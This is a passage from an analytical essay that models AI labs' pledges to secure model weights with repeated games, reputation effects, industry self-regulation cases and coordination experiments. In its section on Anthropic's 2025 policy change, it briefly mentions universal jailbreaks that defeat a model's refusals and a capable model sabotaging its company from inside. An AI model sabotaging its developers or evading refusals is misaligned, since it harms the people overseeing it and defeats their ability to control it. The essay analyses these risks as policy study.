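At six quarters, for example, the threshold is (1 − 0.531)/((3 − 2.874) + (1 − 0.531)) = 0.469/0.594, or about 79%. At seven quarters, cutting corners against a grim rival has a higher payoff than mutual compliance, so no amount of trust is enough.

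Ivaldi and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for two firms that can change prices only occasionally. The longer a firm can undercut its rival before the rival reacts, the more patient both must be.

The six-quarter limit is tight. If an auditor visits once a year and rivals see the result six months later, a lab that relaxes its security just after a visit has six quarters before rivals find out. The limit rises to 13 quarters for more patient labs with δ = 0.95, but falls to three with δ = 0.8.

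Surprise inspections work better than scheduled ones with the same average delay, because a lab can never count on a safe period. Cutting corners for one quarter gains a lab 2. If its rival catches it and punishes it forever, it loses 2 in every later quarter, which is worth 18 today. So a one-in-nine chance of detection each quarter is enough to deter it. With that chance, a lab that kept cheating would be caught after nine quarters on average, which is longer than the fixed delay at which the pledge fails.

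A long lag also means that a smaller temporary temptation is enough to make a lab cheat. If rivals find out after one quarter, a lab would still comply even if it could gain up to 18 by cutting corners in a particular quarter. If they find out after six quarters, it would cheat once the gain in the first quarter rose from 2 to more than about 3.3. A lab racing to finish a major model could easily face an increase of that size.

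Labs with assurance payoffs in each quarter are much less sensitive to delays in detecting cheating. With the numbers used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), a seven-quarter lag raises their belief threshold to about 41%. The threshold never exceeds 67%, however long cheating stays hidden, so a slow audit weakens their pledge but doesn't destroy it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar lag in a race over speed. Two firms can develop AI at full speed or hold back to the pace of safety research, which the paper calls pacing. If the leading model gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, no equilibrium sustains pacing. When it is high enough, pacing can last however slowly rivals learn about each other's unreleased models. In between, pacing is an equilibrium only if this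 lag is below a certain limit, while racing is an equilibrium at any lag. Firms in this middle range need trust as well as fast information, much like labs in the table above.

Their model also includes a loss from delay, which the quarterly game leaves out. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that its rival can't take away after finding out. Time saved by skimping on security might also become a lasting lead, in which case a six-quarter limit is too long. Repetition may even make things worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play strengthens the incentives to compete.

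Fudenberg and Koh suggest that having outside evaluators such as METR work within the companies could shorten the lag. For security pledges, those evaluators would also need to check how a lab protects its weights, since tracking its models' progress wouldn't reveal that.

### Punishing labs that kept their word

Under the grim strategy, a single mistake by an auditor can end a pledge for good. Labs could instead agree to punish cheating for a limited time. With the payoffs used here, a cheater gains 2 for one quarter and loses 2 in each quarter of punishment, so a punishment lasting k quarters deters cheating if δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ 1. One quarter is never enough, but two are enough when δ = 0.9. This assumes that rivals find out after one quarter. If they took six quarters to find out, the punishment would have to last 21 quarters, or more than five years.

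*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows what happens when the evidence of cheating is unreliable. In its model, firms agree to limit output so that prices stay high, but each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced, or just that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then return to limiting output.

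No firm cheats in this equilibrium, because the threat of a price war deters cheating. Every price war therefore follows a fall in demand, and the firms know this. They still start price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce. Green and Porter illustrate the pattern with numbers close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, which imply about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks.

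The same reasoning applies to labs that rely on audits. Suppose the better of the two audits described earlier takes place every quarter. A compliant lab fails it 5% of the time, and a lab that cuts corners fails it 60% of the time. If both labs comply, the chance that at least one fails is f = 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If one cuts corners, the chance is d = 1 − 0.95 × 0.4, or 62%. After any failure, both labs cut corners for k quarters and then start complying again.

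Let V be the total value of this arrangement to a lab, beyond what it would get if both always cut corners:

V = (R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − f) − fδ^(k+1)).

Cutting corners for one quarter raises the chance of punishment by d − f. Punishment makes the lab wait k quarters for V, so cheating doesn't pay if

δ(d − f)(1 − δ^k)V ≥ T − R = 2.

| Length of punishment | Expected cost of cheating | Does it deter? | Average payoff if nobody cheats |
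|---|---|---|---|
| 2 quarters | 1.5 | No | 2.7 |
| 3 quarters | 2.1 | Yes | 2.6 |
| For ever | 5.0 | Yes | 2.1 |

The shortest punishment that deters cheating lasts three quarters (nine months). Neither lab then has any reason to cheat, but false alarms still leave both with poor security about 23% of the time. Permanent punishment deters cheating by a wide margin, but the labs would never comply again after the first false alarm, which would come after about two and a half years on average.

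Ivaldi and colleagues likewise find that firms do best to make price wars just long enough to deter cheating. In their simplified version of Green and Porter's model, even very patient firms cannot sustain collusion if false alarms occur more than half the time. Better audits therefore catch more cheaters and spare the public some needless periods of weak security.

Some conditional pledges propose that a lab match its rival's latest security, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat. This works badly when there are false alarms. Suppose an auditor wrongly reports that B has cut corners. A cuts corners the next quarter, B responds by doing the same the quarter after, and they keep alternating until another mistake interrupts them. Each lab's payoff alternates between 5 and 0. With δ = 0.9, A's total payoff from retaliating is about 26, compared with 30 if it had overlooked the report. A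 patient lab would therefore rather forgive, but a rival that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

### What labs can punish with

Labs that punish a cheat by weakening their own security leave the public worse off, whereas firms that punish one with a price war at least give their customers lower prices. In the earlier example of six labs, if one is careless and the other five retaliate in kind, the chance of at least one theft rises from 20% to 74%.

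The punishment may not do much to the cheat, either. In the model of interdependent security described earlier, a lab suffers from its rival's carelessness only through spillovers. If complying costs c, a careless lab loses L with probability p, and a careless rival inflicts the same loss with probability q, the patience required becomes

δ ≥ (c − pL) / ((1 − p)qL).

With p = 0.2, q = 0.5, L = 100 and a cost of 30, δ must be at least 0.25 for the threat of retaliation to sustain the pledge. If q is only 0.1, the minimum δ rises to 0.625 at a cost of 25 and 0.875 at a cost of 27. Retaliation is therefore weakest when security is expensive and spillovers are small, which may well be true of SL5.

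Retaliation also takes away any competitive edge the cheat gained, but the edge still makes the pledge harder to keep. An edge worth 10 adds 10 both to the gain from cheating and to the loss when retaliation begins. In the example with a cost of 25, that edge raises the required δ from 0.625 to about 0.83.

A lab may not want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. If the cheat apologises and offers to comply again, continuing to punish it gives each lab 1 a quarter instead of 3. But if the other lab forgives after one quarter, the cheat loses only 1.8, less than the 2 it gained. A lab whose leaders care about the public may refuse to weaken its security at all, which is good for the public in the short run but means the lab can't credibly threaten to punish cheating this way.

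Labs also can't switch their security on and off the way firms change prices. A lab could loosen limits on staff access or data transfers for three quarters and then restore them, but it couldn't do the same with the buildings and hardware that SL5 requires. If thieves took its weights during the lapse, resuming compliance wouldn't get them back. In repeated-game models, players face the same choices and payoffs each round, but labs might not after a theft.

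It would be better to punish only the cheat. Green and Porter rule this out in their model because all the firms sell at the same market price. It may be possible in other industries. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival. Labs that share warnings about attacks or test their defences together could exclude a member that broke its pledge, while keeping their own security strong. With δ = 0.9, exclusion would deter cheating only if the cheat lost benefits worth about 2.2 a quarter for as long as it kept cutting corners. Labs may not yet share anything worth that much, and excluding a competitor could raise antitrust problems. Customers and governments can also punish a lab without weakening anyone's security.

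### When the race may end

Punishment needs time to work. Suppose that each quarter there is a chance ρ that one lab makes a breakthrough that ends the contest. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a similar risk from innovation has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from δ to (1 − ρ)δ. With δ = 0.9, this sharply reduces the detection lag that a pledge can survive:

| Chance that the race ends each quarter | Effective discount factor | Longest lag that allows compliance |
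|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 6 quarters |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3 quarters |
| 20% | 0.72 | 2 quarters |
| 30% | 0.63 | 1 quarter |
| 45% | 0.495 | None |

Growth has the opposite effect, because it makes future payoffs larger than today's. If the stakes grow by 5% a quarter and the race has no foreseeable end, the effective discount factor is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the pledge can survive a lag of 12 quarters.

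These calculations leave out the prize for winning, which may be much larger than anything labs earn along the way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, the final prize is 100 and the prize in each round is 4. Abraham and colleagues include a final prize in the repeated version of their model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In each round, AGI arrives with probability z, which ends the game with the payoffs of the one-shot version. Otherwise each country gets an interim return and plays another round. The interim return is C if both keep to the baseline pace, D if both accelerate and F for a country that accelerates alone.

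If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

(z/(1 − z)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − h) < C − F.

As before, A and B are the prizes for first and second place, x is the slower country's chance of winning and h is the shared harm from acceleration. The left-hand side is the net gain from a better chance at the prize, weighted by the odds that AGI arrives in a given round. The right-hand side is what a country loses each round by accelerating alone. If accelerating alone brings higher interim returns as well as a net gain at the end, restraint fails for any value of z.

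Countries that can respond to each other do better. Abraham and colleagues also let them play a grim strategy, under which both accelerate for good once either has done so. Their condition for cooperation can be rearranged as

z(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − z)(F − D) < h + ((1 − z)/z)(C − D).

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating first. If AGI arrives at once, the country has a better chance of winning, and if it doesn't, the country gets a higher interim return for one round. The right side is what it loses, the shared harm h plus the difference between C and D in each remaining round. The expected number of rounds before AGI arrives is (1 − z)/z. When z is close to zero, many rounds remain and cooperation requires little more than C > D. When z is close to one, the condition becomes that of the one-shot game, and countries cooperate only if h exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B).

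A numerical example shows how much the prize matters. Let the interim returns be C = 3, F = 5 and D = 1, with h = 10 and x = 0.3:

| Gap between first and second prize | Cooperation possible if the chance of AGI each round is below |
|---|---|
| 80 | 61% |
| 800 | 13% |
| 8,000 | 4% |

A hundredfold increase in the prize gap lowers the limit from 61% to 4%, because the threat to end cooperation puts only the interim returns and the shared harm at stake, and neither grows with the prize. Labs deciding on security could face the same problem. A lab that expects to automate AI research soon and then stay ahead for good may care little about how its rivals would respond next year.

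Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI, but note that in practice it may rise as research advances. A pledge could then hold for several years and fail as AGI came closer. Labs that foresaw this would expect fewer years of cooperation, so they would have less to lose by cheating early.

In the extreme case, everyone knows in advance which round will be the last. Suppose two labs in a prisoner's dilemma both know that the game will end after eight quarters.

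1. In quarter 8, neither lab can punish the other later, so both cut corners.
2. In quarter 7, both know they will cut corners in quarter 8 whatever they do now. Complying would earn them nothing later, so both cut corners again.
3. The same reasoning applies to quarter 6 and every earlier quarter, back to the first.

Backward induction, which reasons from the last round to the first, leaves mutual corner-cutting as the only equilibrium, however patient the labs are and whether the race lasts eight quarters or eighty. The argument depends on a known end date. If each quarter might be followed by another, there is no certain last round from which to start. Uncertainty about when the race will end can therefore help a pledge hold, as long as the end isn't too likely in any given quarter.

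Backward induction doesn't rule out compliance between labs with assurance payoffs. In the last quarter, each lab still prefers to comply if it expects the other to, so both can comply then and in every earlier quarter. But the belief threshold in the last quarter is back to its one-shot value of 2/3.

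## What reputation does to a pledge

Backward induction assumes that each lab knows exactly what kind of rival it faces. In practice a lab has to judge a rival by its record, and a reputation is what others conclude from that record. Repeated play relies on threats that a lab may not want to carry out, whereas reputation does not. A customer who decides that a lab is careless and moves to a safer one is acting on a new belief, so nobody has to agree on when the punishment starts or how long it lasts.

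### Complying for as long as it pays

The standard models date from 1982. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* both study a chain of shops that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town, and by backward induction it shouldn't fight in any. But if competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain enjoys fighting, an ordinary chain will fight the early ones so that later ones stay away. In a third paper that year, the four economists applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

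Suppose labs A and B know that their game will end after eight quarters. Lab A is either sincere, meaning it always complies, or an opportunist with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). B has the assurance payoffs and considers only the current quarter, so it complies whenever it thinks A is at least 2/3 likely to comply. A gives every quarter equal weight. At the end of each quarter, each lab learns what the other did.

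If B starts out 70% sure that A is sincere, an opportunistic A that cuts corners in the first quarter gets 5, then 1 in each of the other seven, for a total of 12. If it complies for seven quarters and cuts corners only in the last, it gets 7 × 3 + 5 = 26. It therefore behaves exactly like a sincere lab until the final quarter.

Much less trust can be enough. Suppose B thinks there is only a 30% chance that A is sincere. In equilibrium, an opportunist chooses at random near the end whether to comply, and so does B. If opportunists always complied until the last quarter, B would still be only 30% confident then and would cut corners. But if they always stopped a quarter earlier, B would take any lab that still complied for a sincere one, and an opportunist would want to copy it. The last two rows apply if A has complied so far.

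| Quarter | B's belief that A is sincere | Chance that an opportunist complies | Chance that B complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 54% | 100% |
| 7 | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 0% | 38% |

Both labs keep the pledge for five quarters, even though one would like to break it and its rival, B, suspects this. With eight quarters to go, B would comply in the first quarter even if it thought there was a 4% chance that the other lab was sincere.

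But B learns nothing from those five quarters, because both kinds of lab comply in them. A's reputation is also at its best in quarter 8, when an opportunist is certain to cut corners. A long record of kept promises is therefore weak evidence of what a lab will do near the end of a race, and weaker still if keeping them required little sacrifice.

### Who can punish a bad reputation

A lab has a separate reputation with each group it deals with, and the groups differ in what they can do about a broken pledge.

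| Audience | What it can do | Why it may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Move to another lab | Their service works as before after a theft |
| Governments | Withhold contracts or tighten the law | They may want the best model whoever makes it |
| Staff | Resign, turn down offers or report the breach | They may own shares or fear dismissal |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | They have little data for setting a price |
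| Rivals | Relax their own security or stop sharing warnings | They may harm themselves too |

Customers provide most of the money but probably care least about stolen weights, unless they take a theft as a sign that their own data isn't safe either. Staff are better informed, and Amodei's account of recruits who choose between labs suggests that companies care what staff think. An insurer, unusually, can make inspection a condition of cover, so it doesn't have to rely on what a lab publishes.

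### Hidden thefts and bad luck

A lab's reputation for security suffers only when people learn of a failure. At the rates used earlier, a careless lab has a 20% chance of losing its weights each year, a secure lab has a 2% chance, and a quarter of thefts become public. Carelessness therefore raises the yearly chance of exposure by (0.20 − 0.02) × 0.25, or 4.5 percentage points. If exposure would cost the lab 100 in lost business, the added risk outweighs the savings from carelessness only when those savings are less than 4.5 a year. If every theft became public, that threshold would be 18.

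Even a publicly known theft may not show whether a lab was secure or careless. An outsider who was 50% confident that the lab was secure should lower that to about 9% after a theft, since secure labs so rarely lose their weights. But if the thief was a leading intelligence service that gets into secure labs 15% of the time and careless ones 20%, the outsider's confidence should fall only to 43%. The lab can say that nobody could have stopped such an attacker, and it may be right. Careless security also adds just 1.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure in this case. Reputation therefore does least to enforce pledges to meet SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop states. Audits would help because auditors can examine a lab's controls directly, without waiting for a theft.

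### One reputation for a whole industry

If the public can't tell labs apart, a theft from one may damage them all. Suppose each of six labs loses trust worth 10 units. The careless lab bears only 10 of the 60 units lost, so based on this loss alone, it would spend at most a sixth of what preventing the theft is worth to the group. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues more generally that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, which invites free riding.

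The chemical industry had this problem in the 1980s. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between one company and the industry.

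A joint code of conduct can make the problem worse, although it is a natural response. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen". Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all of them have signed the same code, careful and careless companies look alike. Careless companies may be more eager to join, because membership protects them from criticism. King and Lenox add that a trade association can defend a shared reputation by influencing public perception without fixing the underlying problem, whereas fishermen who share a fishing ground can't restore the fish stock that way.

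Companies can also stay out of a pledge and still get many of its collective benefits, as Nash notes about trade associations' environmental codes. A very large company may have so much to lose from damage to the industry's reputation that it acts anyway, as King and Lenox think Du Pont did. The best-known AI labs may be in the same position, though each would still prefer that the others do the work.

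### Anthropic's change of May 2025

A lab that finds its pledge too burdensome can break it in secret or change the text. If it changes the text openly, rivals find out at once and can adjust, so the lab can't exploit them before they notice. It also doesn't literally break its word. But if nobody thinks less of a lab for revising its pledge, the pledge constrains the lab only as long as the lab wants to keep it.

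Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and a designated officer would propose any change to the policy, the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would publish the new text and a log of differences before the change took effect.

The company used this procedure on May 14, 2025. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company promised strong protection of model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The only insiders that the previous version explicitly excluded from this promise were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, which a footnote defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights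 or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends only on access, an employee without hacking skills can count as sophisticated.

Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for its new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

On its website, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". The changelog gave a reason for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security was meant to address:

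- For weapons, the main worry was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk much.
- For models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, the worry was that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal it.

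The argument about weapons is reasonable, although one stolen copy could spread widely. The argument about research is weaker because, under the same policy, ASL-3 security could remain the standard until a model was able to speed up AI progress dramatically. A rival or a government might badly want a model just short of that point, and an obvious way to get it would be through an insider with access.

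AI Lab Watch raised a different objection, that the exception probably covers many employees and that outsiders can often hack an employee and use that person's access. A company that isn't protected against many of its own staff may therefore not be protected against criminal groups, even though the standard still promised that protection. It also presumed that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version.

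That last claim is a guess about motive that the public record doesn't settle. Anthropic had other ways to comply with the old text, which allowed temporary measures such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Anthropic also said it had adopted ASL-3 proactively, before it was sure the model needed it, but the policy required ASL-3 whenever the company couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold. A lab that expected to meet the old standard comfortably would also have had little reason to narrow it a week before relying on it.

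Criticism is the only visible consequence of the change. No customer, government or insurer is known to have penalised Anthropic for it. These groups may have agreed that the revision was minor, missed it, or had no good way to judge how many employees it covered. None of these explanations suggests that a lab has much to fear from narrowing a security pledge in a footnote. Anthropic's much larger rewrite in 2026 drew more argument.

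A company's reputation depends on what most of its audience notices, so how much others learn from an open revision depends on where the company puts it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, and later dropped the promise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported that the main version history on the company's website didn't explicitly flag the removal, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". A careful reader could also find the change in the version 2.2 changelog, which records, under March 2025, a decision to stop promising tests for each new level in advance.

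Still, critics could quote both versions of the insider clause and argue about the reasons, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had kept the old text and ignored it. If they punished open revision as harshly as a secret breach, labs would have less reason to be open. It would make more sense to judge a revision by its timing and reasons, and to be most suspicious when a lab relaxes a standard just before it has to meet it.

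### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care after Bhopal, and King and Lenox date its creation to October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. A company could technically satisfy the call for continuing reductions in waste by using less office paper. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

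King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which removed fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so its trade association could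 have pointed to real progress even if Responsible Care contributed little.

In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies that join may differ from the rest in ways these methods miss. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs the whole company less, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to employment. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than if they had not joined, a difference larger than a typical year's improvement. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), enlarged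 the sample to 3,278 plants.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a more encouraging result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership cut the rate at members' plants from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. It also relies heavily on the correction for which companies chose to join, since members' plants had more accidents than other plants (1.59 per 100 a year, compared with 1.12).

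Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between pollution and accidents to companies' financial incentives. Accidents raise insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many of them by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring the company no profit. If they are right, a voluntary code works best as a reminder to do what is already profitable. A pledge would then lead AI labs to improve staff access controls, but probably not to build the isolated networks of SL5.

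The association later required outside certification, starting in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

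These results suggest that audits alone may not make companies keep a pledge. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan to reduce waste without confirming that the waste is falling. Responsible Care may also have added little to legal requirements by then. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of the code went beyond what the law required by 2002, down from 87% in 1988.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

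American nuclear operators created a much stricter system after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant, compare it with detailed standards and give it a numerical rating. In 2006, the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits.

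If a company doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's president raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done so by 2007, but suspension would have made it hard for a company to get insurance. INPO's ratings are confidential, so the public can't punish a badly run plant for a low rating. But the operators' collective insurer can read the reports, and the chief executives who oversee INPO can put pressure on one another. Most of the pressure that public reputation is supposed to create comes instead from this small, well-informed group.

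In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and the accident rate among workers had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't isolate its contribution to the improvement, because every operator was a member, which left no non-members for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was inspecting the same plants.

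INPO spotted declining performance at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but peer pressure didn't fix it. INPO's president recounted the history in a letter that an executive at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO warned the company's leaders about the decline after an inspection in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, and further visits and private meetings followed. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after outside engineers working there reported that operators had been sleeping on duty. The engineers had gone to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act.

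INPO's inspectors had therefore seen serious trouble at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but their private criticism hadn't fixed it. INPO rated the plant in the lowest category again in September 1987. INPO's president didn't ask the company to show the full findings to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials until January 1988. It took a regulator and people willing to report their colleagues to stop the trouble.

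King and Lenox give several reasons why INPO might have succeeded where Responsible Care didn't. Nuclear power had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish any that cheated. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, puts more weight on a law that in effect made operators insure each other's accidents. Under that law, a badly run plant could cost all the other operators money as well as hurt their reputations.

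| | Responsible Care | INPO | Leading AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | About 180 members | 27 members in 2007 | A handful |
| Who checks | The company itself, later outside certifiers | Expert teams with staff from other operators | Mostly the company and auditors it hires |
| Who sees the results | The trade association | The company and its insurer | Mostly the company |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | Suspension, with loss of insurance | None agreed |
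| Regulator that can stop operations | Not for breaking the code | Yes | None for weak protection of weights |

Like nuclear operators, AI labs are few and have a lot to lose from one another's failures. In most other respects, their arrangements look more like early Responsible Care. The labs could copy some of INPO's features without a new law, for instance by agreeing on a common inspectorate and giving an insurer access to the inspection reports.

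Competition would be harder to overcome. INPO forbids its members to use what they learn for commercial advantage, a rule that power companies could accept fairly easily when regulation limited competition between them. Engineers from a rival lab on an inspection team would see how their competitor stores and moves its most valuable models, and might learn a good deal about its research. The labs could use former employees or government specialists instead, but they would know less about current systems, and the labs' chief executives would face less of the direct peer pressure that INPO relies on.

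## Evidence from experiments and simulated races

The belief threshold is the level of trust a calculating lab would need, but it does not show how much trust real players have or what they do when unsure. Economists have had people play both games for decades, usually for small sums of money, and newer studies add a race in which careless players move faster. None of these studies tests the security of model weights, so they apply to security pledges only by analogy.

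### Groups that sink to the lowest choice

The best-known experiment on trust in larger groups comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, 14 to 16 people privately chose a number from 1 to 7. Each person's pay in dollars depended on that number and on the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen:

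pay = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got $0.10. This is an assurance game with seven levels of effort, in which one player's low choice reduces everyone's payoff. Every outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium.

*When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of such experiments, reports that choices fell quickly to 1 and stayed there. Some groups then played an easier version, in which choosing too high a number cost nothing, and soon reached the best outcome. Their choices fell again when the cost returned. Pairs did much better, but only if each person kept the same partner from round to round.

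Under the formula, the larger the group, the more trust in each member a player needs to justify a higher choice. Raising a choice by one step gains 10 cents if everybody else is at least that high and loses 10 cents otherwise, so it raises expected earnings if the chance that everybody else is that high exceeds 50%. In a pair, that means 50% trust in one person. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, it means about 95% trust in each of the other 15, and for six labs with these payoffs it would mean about 87%. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also links the pattern to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what others will do.

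Later experimenters saw the same collapse in groups as small as six, the number of companies that signed the White House accord. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in and outside the laboratory. Groups did better when the best outcome paid more, when a mistaken choice cost less, and when they had more rounds to experiment. In one study with 101 possible choices instead of seven, groups gradually moved to higher choices, though they also had twice as many rounds. Labs might therefore do better to raise their security in small steps that rivals can see and match than to promise SL5 all at once. The players in the original experiment learned only their own pay, from which they could work out the lowest choice but not who had made it, so they couldn't try to persuade that person to choose a higher number.

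### Promises before and after the choice

Players in these groups couldn't talk to each other. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested what happened when pairs could send messages first. In its simplest game, a safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did, while a risky choice paid 1,000 if both made it and nothing otherwise, so the belief threshold was 80%. People played 22 rounds with changing partners. In the last 11, both took the risk in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player could announce a plan and 90% when both could. The one-way figure had been 65% in the first 11 rounds, so a single promise may become less effective as players gain experience. In games with a third option that would have helped both players but that neither had a selfish reason to choose, two-way messages didn't always reduce coordination failures.

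In the simplest game, the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to choose it gained nothing by misleading the partner. Aumann's objection to cheap talk therefore has little force there. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested the objection by making the safe choice pay 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. Both players could send messages, and 81% of the messages promised the risky choice, but players made that choice only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When both players had promised it, they kept their word half the time, compared with 96% in a rerun of the earlier game. Part of the gap may be because players needed to be more confident that their partner would take the risk (87.5% instead of 80%), but the incentive to mislead is the more obvious difference.

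Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested whether the timing of a player's promise matters. The 252 participants, nearly all undergraduates in Barcelona, played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about $10 each. One player in each pair could send a written message. The assurance games had thresholds from 2/3 to 7/8, and in all of them a player who planned to choose the safe action had a reason to lie.

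| Condition | Messages that promised cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | None possible | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Assurance game, message after choice | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. In the assurance game, the same kind of message led most pairs to the better equilibrium, as Farrell and Rabin had suspected.

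The 38% is harder to interpret because the six groups that chose first and wrote messages afterwards varied so much. Two cooperated almost always, two almost never, and two were still mixed at the end. On the strictest statistical test, they did not differ significantly from players who had no messages. The order of choosing and writing clearly matters, though, as it would for a lab that fixed its security budget before making a pledge.

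The results of the two experiments on Aumann's objection also differ. Charness used the payoffs of Clark, Kay and Sefton with one-way written messages and got mutual cooperation in 84% of cases. The difference could come from having one sender instead of two, from using paper instead of computer messages, or from differences between the students. Lab pledges are usually mutual and public, so they are closer to the two-way experiments, where the results ranged from very good to poor depending on how much a player could gain by lying.

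### Cooperation in repeated dilemmas

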